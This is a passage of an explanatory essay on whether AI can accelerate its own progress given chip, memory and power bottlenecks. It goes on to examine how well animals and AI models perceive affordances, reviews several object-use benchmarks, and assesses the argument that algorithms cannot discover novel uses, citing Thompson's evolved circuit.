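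AI systems doing research might also get around the shortage by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the full scale predicted the full-scale result, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful tests. Human researchers already extrapolate this way, and the conclusion would change if skill at it grew, but not if it stayed constant. The data end before AI systems did much research, so they contain no evidence on whether AI would increase that skill.

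### Feedback loops in AI research

Better algorithms produce more capable models, which can help to find still better algorithms. Against this, the easiest improvements tend to come first, so each new one takes more effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the loop would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. Their condition is

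r × e × c > 1

Here r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The term c is the number of points that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It is about 6.5. The term e is the increase in research effort that one extra point brings. With these values, e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

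Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual value from reports by engineers at Anthropic that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points over the same period, so each point raised productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). That is below the threshold, so they conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the loop seems to be getting stronger.

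Plausible changes to the inputs could reverse this result. If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate they list has it, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But the engineers' gains are self-reported, and the true gain may well have been twofold, in which case each point brought only 4%. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year without a matching rise in progress, r is lower and the threshold higher. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but nobody outside the companies can yet say which side of the threshold the companies are on.

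Acceleration could also be brief. AI may be good at speeding up the programs that run on chips, since the result can be checked with a timer, and worse at designing new kinds of network. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Once AI has made such improvements, the parts it can't improve take up most of the remaining time, as in Amdahl's law. However, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), another theoretical model, shows that when organisations share their discoveries, the research community can have a self-amplifying loop even if no single organisation does.

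### Chips, memory and power in late 2026

The loop in algorithms depends on physical supplies that it does not produce, and in late 2026 several of them were short, most clearly memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) reports that Samsung had already allocated all its 2027 production of HBM4, the newest type it was mass-producing. Samsung's sales chief for memory attributed the shortage to coming generations needing larger chips with more metal layers, so that each wafer yields fewer of them and factories have to give up production of ordinary memory to make them.

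Samsung planned to raise its investment by 62% in 2026, to $63 billion, but still expected the gap between chip supply and demand to widen in 2027, according to Новини.LIVE's *Samsung предупредила об обострении дефицита оперативной памяти и микросхем в 2027 году* (2026). Its rival SK Hynix expected the memory shortage to last until 2030. Customers had signed long-term contracts for more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028, and one of its new plants, costing $13 billion, would not open until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

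Memory makers have an interest in predicting strong demand, as TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026) notes. The contracts are better evidence than the forecasts because customers have committed money. But shortages in this industry have often ended in gluts, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility of overcapacity this time too.

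Processors were also scarce. TSMC's most advanced production lines were in short supply in September (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). In July its chief executive had called packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put TSMC's packaging capacity at about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and its target for 2027 at 227,000. Chipmaking tools that used to arrive in three to six months were taking up to eight. Testing had also become a bottleneck because Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly took three to four times as long to test as the previous generation.

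Supply is still growing very fast, but these shortages mean it is growing more slowly than demand. TSMC's plan would more than double its packaging capacity in a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

Electricity is harder to summarise because it varies by place. A solar farm can go up in about a year, while a long transmission line often takes ten, largely because of permits and disputes over land. Local opposition can stop a data centre even where power is available. In the United States, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, developers cancelled projects worth $85 billion. Cheaper chips or better algorithms would not have secured the permission these projects lacked.

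### Could AI produce its own inputs?

People who expect a self-sustaining AI industry point out that people and machines make all these physical inputs from raw materials and energy. If AI could do the thinking and robots the manual work, which today's robots can do only in narrow settings, the industry could make its own chips, power plants and robots. It would then grow as fast as it could copy itself. If it doubled its equipment every year, it would be about a thousand times larger after ten years. The world economy, growing about 3% a year, takes more than 20 years to double.

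A weaker version of this loop already exists without robots. Better models earn more money, which pays for more chips, which produce better models. The revenue of leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year. At that rate, a company whose revenue equalled 0.1% of world output would overtake all of world output in a little over six years. Growth in AI revenue therefore has to slow soon unless AI makes the rest of the economy grow far faster than it ever has.

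On the bottleneck view, even a small outside input can hold back the whole industry. Suppose an automated industry makes 95% of what it needs and could double that part every year, but the other 5% grows by 3% a year and nothing can replace it. Once any spare stock runs out, the whole industry also grows by 3% a year. If a substitute exists, the slow-growing 5% hardly matters. The disagreement is again about σ, and the software studies provide little guidance because they cover human reviewers over a few years, not lithography machines over decades. High prices give companies a strong reason to look for substitutes, and AI may be good at finding them.

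Construction time sets another limit. Suppose a chip plant takes three years to build and its output pays for ten more plants in that time. Capacity then grows 11-fold in three years, or about 2.2-fold a year. That is extremely fast for heavy industry but slower than the recent growth in computing capacity. Faster growth would require faster construction or more computation per wafer.

Forecasts partly reflect these disagreements. In a 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predictions) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. The survey forecasts and Clark's could both be right, since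 such a system might write all the software for its successor but still have to wait for other companies to deliver the chips.

The table separates what machines might eventually do from what would still take time if they did it.

| Input | Could AI and robots supply it? | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking tools | In principle, yes | Building plants, processing wafers, fixing defects |
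| Electricity | In principle, yes | Building power stations and lines |
| Buildings and repair | In principle, yes | Delivering heavy parts, letting concrete harden |
| Laboratory experiments | In principle, yes | Growing cells, waiting for patients' outcomes |
| Checking results | Where a reliable test exists | Results that appear only after years of use |
| Legal permission | Only the paperwork | Hearings, appeals, votes |
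| Goals | Only if people accept the AI's choices | People reaching agreement |

Greater intelligence can shorten some of the physical waits. Early trials of HIV drugs had to wait until patients fell ill or died. Researchers later found that the amount of virus in the blood predicted these outcomes, so trials could produce results within months. But they had to follow patients for years to establish this. AI could propose such shortcuts for other diseases much faster than people do, but each would need a slow test before anyone could rely on it.

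Legal permission and goals depend on authority more than ability. A planning committee's approval counts because the law gives the committee that power. An AI system that perfectly predicted the committee's decisions would still have no right to make them. Governments could transfer that power to AI systems at any level of capability, even one that turned out to be too low.

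## How well do animals and AI systems perceive what they can do with things?

Robots can take over physical work only if they can tell what they are able to do with the things around them. The psychologist James J. Gibson called such possibilities affordances, and argued that people and other animals see them directly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs*, quote his claim that when we look at objects we perceive "their affordances, not their qualities". On this view, someone who looks at a door sees something to push or unlock, without first registering a tall flat panel with hinges and then working out that it opens.

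### The body sets the limits

An affordance depends on the body as well as the object. Pezzulo and colleagues list size, strength and skill among the factors that determine whether an animal can reach, grasp or climb something.

In 1984 William Warren tested this idea with stairs. Tall people judged higher steps to be climbable than short people did, but both groups put the limit at about the same fraction of their own leg length L:

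highest climbable step ≈ 0.88 × L

A person with 70-centimetre legs would put the limit for a climbable step at about 62 centimetres, and a person with 90-centimetre legs at about 79. A 70-centimetre step is therefore climbable for the second person but not for the first. If people judged steps by height alone, they would all set the same limit.

The experiment supports the view that people see steps in proportion to their bodies. It is weaker evidence that they see this proportion directly, as Gibson claimed, because someone who estimated the step's height and compared it with their known leg length would give the same answers. A robot could make the same comparison if it had accurate measurements of its own body.

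Affordances also change as an animal moves. As a lion approaches a gazelle, the gazelle comes within reach and loses ways to escape. An animal can create affordances deliberately. A monkey walks out along a branch to bring a fruit within reach, and a boxer steps closer to an opponent to make a jab possible.

Movement also helps animals see. *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (Rutar, Markelius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat that sways its head before it pounces. Near objects shift more than distant ones when the head moves, so the cat can judge their distance. If the head moves 5 centimetres sideways, an object half a metre away shifts by about 6 degrees, and one 5 metres away by about half a degree. Three-month-old babies also use motion, seeing two touching objects as separate if one moves relative to the other.

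### Several actions compete

Paul Cisek, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, proposes that the brain prepares several possible actions at once and that these actions compete. This differs from a simple account of behaviour, in which the brain works out what is there, decides what to do, and then plans the movement. Pezzulo and colleagues, who include Cisek, describe how this competition might work when a monkey reaches for fruit.

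The dorsal stream, a pathway from the visual areas towards the top of the brain, uses spatial information to specify which actions are currently possible. It has partly separate circuits for different kinds of action, such as climbing, reaching and handling objects. The ventral stream, which runs lower down and helps to recognise objects, works with frontal regions to supply the information for choosing between these actions. If reaching wins, several possible reaches then compete. Once one wins, the brain starts the movement and steers it using visual feedback and the cerebellum's prediction of what the eyes are about to see. Meanwhile, the hand takes on the shape of the object being reached for, such as a piece of fruit.

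The competition can include actions that aren't possible yet. Suppose a small fruit within reach would give a monkey 2 units of energy. A bigger one would give 6, but reaching it uses 1 unit and means walking along a branch that has only a 60% chance of holding. The walk is worth 0.6 × 6 − 1 = 2.6 units on average, more than the small fruit. If the branch starts to creak and the chance falls to 40%, the walk is worth only 1.4 units, and the monkey does better to turn back for the small fruit. The right choice can change halfway through an action, which is a good reason for the brain to keep alternatives ready.

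The values in this competition come from the animal's own body, so a fruit is worth more to a hungry monkey than to one that has just eaten. Pezzulo and colleagues contrast this with AI systems, whose goals people usually supply. They also warn that their account assigns functions to brain regions more neatly than the evidence allows, since each function is spread over large circuits.

Options compete in language models as well as in brains. A language model gives every possible next token a probability before the software picks one. The brain's options, by contrast, are movements fitted to one particular body, and the brain keeps re-evaluating them while the body is moving.

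### Action first or language first?

Pezzulo and colleagues argue that animals and AI systems acquire their knowledge of the world in opposite orders. Animals first learn what happens when they act, and humans then attach words to that knowledge. Robot developers usually start with a model trained on text and add images and actions later.

The argument rests on the idea of a world model. In the simplified definition they use, it has two parts: an estimate of the state of the world, including things the animal can't observe directly, and a rule for how actions change that state:

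next state = f(present state, action)

To act on the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile", a robot must determine where the cup is, whether its arm can reach it, how hard it can squeeze and what will happen if it lets go. A child has usually dropped or broken a few things before learning the word "fragile", and so can connect the word to that experience. A robot may run on a language model trained on thousands of sentences about fragile cups and still have no estimate of the force that would crack one.

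Even very simple animals have some knowledge of their own actions. The worm *C. elegans* has fewer than 400 neurons. When researchers held one still and recorded 109 of them, the neurons went through patterns of activity that correspond to seven movement states, including crawling forwards, reversing and turning. The worm received no feedback from movement, so its nervous system must have generated these patterns itself. Pezzulo and colleagues regard this as a minimal world model that covers the worm's own movements and very little of its surroundings.

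Larger brains seem to reuse movement circuits for more abstract tasks. In one experiment, rats held down a lever while a tone changed in pitch and let go when the tone reached a target pitch. Some of the brain cells that fire at particular places when a rat explores a room also fired at particular pitches. In another experiment, people learned how competent and how popular some fictional characters were, and brain scans showed a pattern like the one that grid cells produce during navigation. Broca's area, which is important in language, also helps put movements in order.

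These findings show that the brain uses some of the same circuits for movement and abstract thought, but not that abstract thought would be impossible for a system that had never moved. Evolution modifies existing structures, so it might have reused a navigation circuit for social judgements even if other circuits would have worked as well.

Pezzulo and colleagues accept that their examples don't settle whether training on data that someone else has collected will run into a fundamental limit. They say both routes might lead to similar knowledge of some subjects, such as space. Neuroscience also doesn't yet offer engineers a method precise enough to follow. Text is plentiful, compact and suited to existing chips, while a robot's experience is slow and expensive to collect. Engineers may therefore start with language more because that is easiest to build than because it works best.

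A direct test would compare two robots with equal amounts of physical practice, one that started from a language model and one that didn't. The second would probably do worse at first, because text contains much useful knowledge about objects. If the argument for grounding is right, the second would do better than the first in situations that people rarely write about, such as how a half-full bag of rice slumps when someone lifts it by one corner.

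### What models see in a photograph

Wang and colleagues tested multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on 2,000 questions about affordances. Of these, 1,282 concern what an object's basic properties allow. The other 718 concern either affordances that change with time, culture or the person, or objects that look like something else, such as a pillow shaped like a fire hydrant. The questions refer to each object only as "this object", so a model has to recognise it from the picture.

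Most questions have several correct options, and nobody tells the model how many. An answer earns a point only if it includes all the correct options and no others. The table compares people with the best of 17 models in each category.

| Type of question | People, lowest to highest | Best model | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic properties | 82–86% | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Changes with time | 81–84% | 13.3% | 1.4% |
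| Depends on culture | 79–85% | 24.6% | 0.9% |
| Depends on the individual | 76–82% | 12.3% | 0.1% |
| Misleading appearance | 84–87% | 69.5% | 44.9% |
| All questions | 81–85% | 18.1% | 5.6% |

The row on individuals is closest to Warren's experiment. Its examples include a ledge that only people with long enough legs can sit on and a pushchair that seats a baby but not an adult. Most models scored below 7% on such questions, so they were particularly bad at the feature that Gibson thought essential.

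But the gap with people is smaller than these scores suggest. Experts and models made the test hard by taking turns revising the questions until the model got them wrong, but nobody removed the questions that people found easy. Similarly, a student who knows 80% of a subject would score zero on an exam made up only of questions they had already got wrong, while a classmate who knew no more might do quite well.

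The scoring widens the gap further. If a question has five options and a model judges each one correctly 60% of the time, independently, it gets all five right only 8% of the time (0.6⁵). A person who is right about 92% of the options gets all five right 66% of the time. Wang and colleagues also report errors for single options, and people are still far ahead on this measure. People misjudged 7–10% of options, while Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best model overall, misjudged 40%, only slightly better than the 48% expected from random choice.

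Part of the problem was that the models selected too few options. Gemini 2.0 Pro's choices were right 68% of the time, but it found only 39% of the correct options. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 42%, compared with 53% for random choice. A model that treated each question as having one correct answer would produce similar results even if it understood the object quite well.

Some of the questions aren't really about affordances. One option for a compass is that it helps to find directions, which is something a person can do with it. Another is that it works by the Earth's magnetic field, which is a fact about physics. The paper also has errors. Its text puts the best model 14.62 percentage points behind the best human score, but its table shows a gap of 67 points. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't show how well the leading models of late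 2026 would do.

### A key as a knife

Using an object in an unusual way is harder than recognising its normal use. People often overlook a possible tool because they think only of its usual purpose, which psychologists call functional fixedness. MacGyver, a 2023 collection of problems, tested whether language models could overcome this. In one problem, someone has to remove debris from the bottom of a deep pool with a short skimmer, a broken foam noodle, leaky goggles and long tongs. Such problems have many possible solutions, so researchers often had another model grade the answers.

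Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) designed *CreativityBench* as a test with definite answers. They had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, describe about 3,800 household objects, divide them into 26,000 parts, and list the properties of each part and what someone could do with it. The entries distinguish between states of the same object. For example, an empty vacuum bag can store things, and a full one can serve as a cushion.

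GPT-5.2 then wrote 14,000 problems, starting each one from its answer. For example, given that the hard tip of a key can cut tape, it might describe someone who has to open a taped box without a knife. The software adds 3 to 12 other objects to the scene. The model being tested reads a description of every object and part, and has to name the right object and part and explain how to use it.

| Who chose | Right object | Right object and part |
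|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57% | 12% |
| Average of ten models | 51% | 19% |
| People, on 100 of the problems | 45% | 15% |
| Random choice (estimate) | 14% | 2% |

The models' average score falls by 63% when they also have to name the part. Qian and colleagues conclude that models can find a plausible object but often fail to identify what makes it useful. The drop doesn't include the models' explanations of how to use the object, which another model graded separately. For the main results, it graded explanations only when the object and part were right. On a scale of 1 to 5, those explanations averaged 3.6 for whether someone could carry them out and 3.2 for how well they fitted the object's physical properties.

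Some of this drop is expected, because naming both the object and the part correctly is harder than naming the object alone. When the models chose the right object, they also chose the right part 37% of the time. Guessing the part would have been right about 15% of the time, since the objects have about seven parts each. The models can evidently identify parts better than chance, but not reliably.

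The most surprising result in the table is that ten volunteers with a background in science or engineering did slightly worse than the average model. With only 100 problems, a difference of 4 or 5 percentage points could be due to chance, but the result doesn't show that people are better at this task. Qian and colleagues blame the effort of keeping track of so many written descriptions. That is plausible, because a person in a real kitchen would pick up the key and look at it. If this explanation is right, the score partly measures the ability to keep track of long lists, where a computer has an advantage.

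The answer key is another weakness, because a model wrote the descriptions, problems and solutions, and a model also checked that no other object in the scene would work better. If GPT-5.2 was wrong about how stiff a plastic lid is, a model that shared the mistake would earn a point, while a person who had handled such lids might lose one. GPT-5.2 didn't do especially well on the test, so helping to write it seems to have given it little advantage.

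After giving their own answers, the human volunteers rated the official ones as moderately persuasive, at 3.6 out of 5 on average. A model acting as judge preferred the official solution to the wrong answers more than 95% of the time, but it was also given the written justification for the official solution, which weakens this evidence.

Some comparisons within the test are more informative than its overall scores, because these weaknesses affect both sides of each comparison. The models did worse when the solution was a rare use of an object than when it was a common one, and this difference was smaller for people. This suggests that models rely more on uses they have often read about. Telling the models to reason step by step about parts and properties changed their scores very little.

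### Looking before answering

Animals look around, pick things up and turn them over, and they are most curious about what they can learn from. Pezzulo and colleagues describe this in terms of expected information gain, a measure of how much an action is likely to reduce uncertainty. If one of eight objects is the right tool and all are equally likely, a glance that rules out four of them provides one bit of information, while going back to an object already examined thoroughly provides none.

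The models in CreativityBench explored badly. In one version of the test, run on a tenth of the problems, they had to ask for each object's description instead of receiving all of them at the start. GPT-5.2's score fell from 14% to 8% and Qwen3-32B's from 25% to 7%. Both models usually answered after two or three turns. When GPT-5.2 got both the object and the part wrong, it had asked for the right object's description only 8% of the time.

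The same team built a version with pictures, MM-CreativityBench, which has 333 problems and which Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*. A model is first given a view of a whole room and can then retrieve a closer view of an object or one of its parts. An image generator made the pictures, and the team adds a short written note where a picture leaves a property unclear. People checked and corrected the problems, so this test depends less than the earlier one on a model's judgement.

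Every untrained model named the right object and part in less than a quarter of the problems. Qwen3-VL-32B did best with 24.0% (80 problems), and GPT-5.4 scored 19.2% (64 problems). Looking at more objects did not ensure a higher score. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B looked at five objects on average and GPT-5.4 at fewer than two, yet they scored the same. In many cases, a model looked at the right part but chose another.

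Qian and colleagues then trained small models on 868 other problems. In the first stage, the model imitated good searches step by step. In the second, it learned to prefer the sound one of two responses to the same situation. The other response was fluent but wrong, for example because it gave an object a property that the picture didn't support. The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion weights.

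| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | Right object | Right object and part | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 15.6% | 18.9 |
| Imitation only | 36.9% | 20.4% | 17.9 |
| Comparison only | 54.7% | 24.0% | 12.8 |
| Both | 58.3% | 41.7% | 6.2 |

After both stages of training, the model solved 139 problems, up from 52 and more than twice as many as GPT-5.4, and it needed a third as many turns as before. It returned to a part it had already examined in 9% of the problems, down from 47% before training.

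A model of modest size improved greatly with fewer than a thousand practice problems, which is good evidence that the original low scores did not reflect a fixed limit of such models. The training and test problems had no objects in common, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers. But both sets came from the same database and procedure, and GPT-5.4 helped to write both the problems and the model searches. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning what kind of answer the designers prefer. Testing the trained model on problems from another group, or with real objects, would help to show how much.

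In one problem, a metal towel hook is pressing into a painted wall, and the user needs something small to protect the paint. The untrained model chose a microfibre towel, which earns no points. The trained model chose the official answer, the rubber pad on the end of a shower curtain rod. Rubber does stay in place better than cloth, but many people would use the towel, if only because the rod may need its pad to hold up the curtain.

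Qian and colleagues reply that they need a single answer to compare models consistently, and that they don't claim no other solution could work. Using a single answer is reasonable for ranking models or measuring whether one has improved, but it makes the scores a poor estimate, probably too low, of how often a model's suggestions would work in practice. The main results also include only models, so they don't show how well people would do with the same pictures.

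The two tests also gave some conflicting results. Extra objects with similar uses made the problems easier in the written version, perhaps because they hinted at the solution, but similar objects made the problems harder in the picture version. Common uses were easier than rare ones in the written version but not in the picture version. Since both tests draw on the same database, these findings seem to depend on the format, and it would be unwise to treat them as general facts about AI.

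Every accepted use in these tests was already in the database, so the tests can't show whether an algorithm could discover a use that nobody had listed.

### From separate skills to a whole task

Rutar and colleagues object more generally to tests of this kind. To deal with objects, people and animals combine the abilities to separate a scene into things, predict how those things will behave, and recognise what they can do with them. AI tests usually examine one ability at a time and supply the results of the others. CreativityBench, for example, gives the model a list of objects already divided into parts, with the stiffness and sharpness of each part written down. The model therefore doesn't have to decide which features of an object are worth noticing, which may be the hardest step.

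Their example of a whole task is a trip to the supermarket. A shopper has to notice what an avocado looks like but doesn't plan each step of the walk there. They put on a glove, bag the avocados and weigh them, while ignoring the music and avoiding someone who is about to turn into the aisle. If the shop has run out of something, they choose a substitute. A machine could pass a separate test for each of these skills and still be unable to do the shopping.

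A robot has to combine knowledge of what objects are for with a judgement of what its own body can do with them. The most common approach is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Many of these models are built from a language model, so they start with a lot of knowledge about what cups and doors are for. That knowledge comes from people and describes what human bodies can do. A model may have learned from text that a person can pick up a mug by its body, but a gripper that opens 8 centimetres can't hold a 9-centimetre-wide mug that way and has to use the handle. Like the people in Warren's experiment, the robot has to judge the object's size relative to its own. Putting the same model into a different robot changes which actions are possible, even with the same objects.

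Pezzulo and colleagues list continual learning, flexible use of knowledge in new tasks and reliable interaction with people in real surroundings as unsolved problems for these systems. All three matter more in a home than in a factory. The 96% success rate of Gemini Robotics 2.5, mentioned earlier, comes from production lines, where the robot handles a limited range of parts that arrive in much the same way all day. An unfamiliar home has drawers that stick, transparent glasses and objects the robot has never seen, often piled up. We therefore can't use the factory figure to estimate how often the robot would succeed there.

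Even 96% would not be enough for many household jobs, because errors add up over a series of actions, as they do in a language model's long tasks. If clearing a table takes 20 actions, a robot that gets each one right 96% of the time clears it without a mistake only 44% of the time. At 80%, which might be more realistic in an unfamiliar kitchen, it would clear the table without a mistake about once in 90 attempts.

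Noticing a failure and trying again helps a great deal. If a robot with a 96% success rate could repeat each failed action once, with the same chance of success, it would clear the table 97% of the time instead of 44%. A second try works when a spoon slips out of the gripper but not when a glass has already hit the floor, so a home robot also has to recognise in advance which actions it can't undo.

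## Can an algorithm discover a use that nobody listed in advance?

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no algorithm can discover a truly new use for an object, and that artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible on any ordinary computer. By an algorithm they mean any process that a Turing machine could run, which includes every neural network on a digital chip. Their argument has six steps:

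1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
2. Nobody can deduce one use of an object from another.
3. An algorithm can only make deductions within its ontology, the set of categories, properties and rules that its designers gave it, explicitly or implicitly.
4. An algorithm therefore can't find a use that its ontology doesn't already imply.
5. General intelligence requires finding such uses.
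6. So no algorithm can have general intelligence.

Their main example is an engine block. Its makers designed it to drive a car, but it can also be the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. The number of further uses depends on what people want, what they can do and what else is at hand, all of which change. In 1950, nobody would have listed propping up a phone during a video call as a use for a coffee mug.

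An object's uses also don't follow from one another. An engine block works as a paperweight because it is heavy, and a bag of sand would also work. The engine block can crack coconuts because it has hard, sharp corners. Someone who knew only that it held down paper could not infer that it would crack a coconut.

Roli and colleagues illustrate the limits of algorithms with a planning program, which searches for a series of actions that leads to a goal. The program could find the coconut trick if its designers had encoded the facts that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that breakable things break when they hit such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. But then the designers would have made the discovery themselves. A program's possibilities are limited like those of Lego bricks, which fit together in a vast number of ways, but only as their shape allows. Someone with sticky tape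 and a knife can join and cut the bricks in ways that nobody could predict from a list of parts.

On this account, learning from data doesn't remove the limit, because it starts from categories that someone has chosen. A program needs the categories "raven" and "black" before it can learn that all ravens are black. Similarly, a program that learned to turn engine blocks into better paperweights would never discover that an engine block can also crack coconuts.

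### Why only living things would have affordances

Roli and colleagues also argue from goals. An affordance helps or hinders something an agent wants, so a system that wants nothing has no affordances. They hold that only living things want anything, because only living things are autopoietic, or self-producing. A cell's enzymes help to make the cell's parts, including more enzymes, and a cell that stops this work dies. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell whatever anyone else thinks, and a bacterium that swims towards sugar acts on its own behalf. They add that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, whereas an organism's actions also come from its own internal organisation and history.

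Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes three differences between organisms and algorithms. One is that autopoiesis, or self-production, gives an organism its own goal of staying alive, while an algorithm gets its goals from people. Another is embodiment. Software is kept separate from hardware, so companies can copy models exactly, whereas a cell's genes encode the enzymes that read them.

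The remaining difference is between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a definite starting point, goal and set of moves. Jaeger argues that an algorithm always exists in a small world of its code, its data and the machine it runs on. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they first have to work out what the problem is. He thinks no algorithm can do this in general, because a search needs a set of options, and choosing the options already requires knowing what is relevant.

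### Robots and other objections

Roli and colleagues argue that a robot doesn't escape from a small world just by bumping into things its designers never thought about. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. By moving at random, the robot might hit the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it would have no way to know that these properties matter and that the block's position doesn't. If the solution takes several steps, the robot gets no sign of progress until the coconut opens. It could succeed only by luck, after an unknown length of time.

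They also consider objections about software. Deep-learning systems find patterns that nobody specified, but people choose the data and the measure of success. A chess program can surprise its makers, but its moves follow from its rules. Their claim covers only systems equivalent to Turing machines, so they accept that future technology, such as robots built from living cells, might overcome the limit.

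A harder objection, which they call quite serious, is that nobody may be able to tell real agency from a good imitation. They reply that their account of agency explains more than the alternative because it also covers how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt the account, but it doesn't identify a task at which the imitation would fail. Someone who wants to know what AI will be able to do needs such a task.

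### Does a neural network only deduce?

The premise that algorithms only deduce is true of a computer's individual steps. Given the same weights, input and random numbers, a program should always produce the same output. But the claim the output represents need not follow deductively from the evidence. A weather program calculates every step by fixed rules, and its forecast can be wrong even if all its measurements are right. A valid deduction from true premises can't be wrong, so the forecast is a guess about the world.

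A network can make similar guesses about tools. Suppose that, after training on stones, hammers and pillows, a network scores an object's ability to crack coconuts as

0.6 × hardness + 0.4 × sharpness

with both properties on a scale from 0 to 1. An engine block with a hardness of 0.9 and a sharpness of 0.7 gets a score of 0.82, although nobody has told the network that engine blocks crack anything. Roli and colleagues could answer that the use was implicit in the categories of hardness and sharpness, which people supplied. In a large network, however, people usually supply only pixels or tokens, and training produces whatever internal features reduce the errors.

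Pixels are also a predefined ontology, but they can depict objects that nobody has invented yet. Written English is just as flexible, since a sentence about a new use for an engine block needs no new letters. If an idea counts as implicit whenever existing symbols can express it, then nobody has ever written down a new idea. If "implicit" means something narrower, Roli and colleagues need a way to tell which discoveries a network's training already implies, and they don't provide one.

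### Trying instead of listing

An algorithm doesn't need a list of uses if it can generate actions and try them. A robot arm with six joints, each with 100 possible positions, has 10¹² possible postures and 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of ten postures. Its designers had to specify only the joints, but these sequences include every use of an engine block that the arm can carry out in ten moves at that precision, even uses that nobody has thought of.

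Roli and colleagues are right that blind search is hopeless, because no robot could try 10¹²⁰ sequences, but feedback and prior knowledge can guide a search. Suppose opening a coconut takes three steps, and a random action has a 1 in 100 chance of being right at each step. If the robot gets no feedback until the coconut opens, it needs about a million three-step attempts on average. If it can detect when each step has worked, it needs only about 300 actions. The robot could also start with suggestions from a language model, which has learned from text about hard corners and brittle shells. These suggestions are often wrong, as the benchmark scores showed, but they can be far better than random movements.

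Animals face the same search. Roli and colleagues note that Caledonian crows can solve tool problems that take several steps, and attribute this to semiosis, the making of meaning. But they don't explain how semiosis leads a crow to find the relevant property of a stick before giving up. Without that explanation, the difficulty they raise for the robot also applies to the crow.

### A circuit that exploited unknown physics

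*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) reports an experiment in which a search algorithm used physical effects that its designer had not modelled. The task was to make a chip distinguish tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple cells whose functions and connections a computer can change. Thompson used 100 of its 4,096 cells and gave them no clock. Many people thought the task was impossible because each cell responds in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts 100,000 billionths of a second.

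A string of 1,800 bits described each configuration of the cells. Thompson started with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one into the real chip and played it five half-second bursts of each tone. Configurations scored well if their average output voltage differed greatly between the two tones. The program then copied the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining and mutating existing strings, choosing high scorers more often. On average, 2.7 bits mutated in each new string. Each test took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

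The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. By generation 650, its output was mostly high for the low tone but still copied the high one. Occasional errors continued until around generation 4,100, after which the output was a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other.

The final circuit needed only 32 cells. The chip's makers meant each cell to act as a logic gate with an output of 0 or 1, but in the evolved circuit they worked as analogue amplifiers. Some of the 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same type, much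 as Hinton's account of mortal computation would predict. Later simulations failed to reproduce the circuit's behaviour, and the physical effect behind its timing remained unexplained.

This is a counterexample to the claim that an algorithm can't exploit a property outside its ontology. The algorithm worked with bit strings and scores, and neither contained information about interactions between unconnected cells. Thompson deliberately let the search use whatever the silicon offered, but he didn't specify these interactions.

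Roli and colleagues base their pessimism about artificial evolution on simulations such as Avida, in which small programs copy themselves and compete. Some of these programs become parasites, but they can use a new food source only if the designers have programmed it to be usable as food. Everything in Avida behaves as its code specifies. Thompson's algorithm, by contrast, tested its designs on a real object, which had properties that nobody had programmed.

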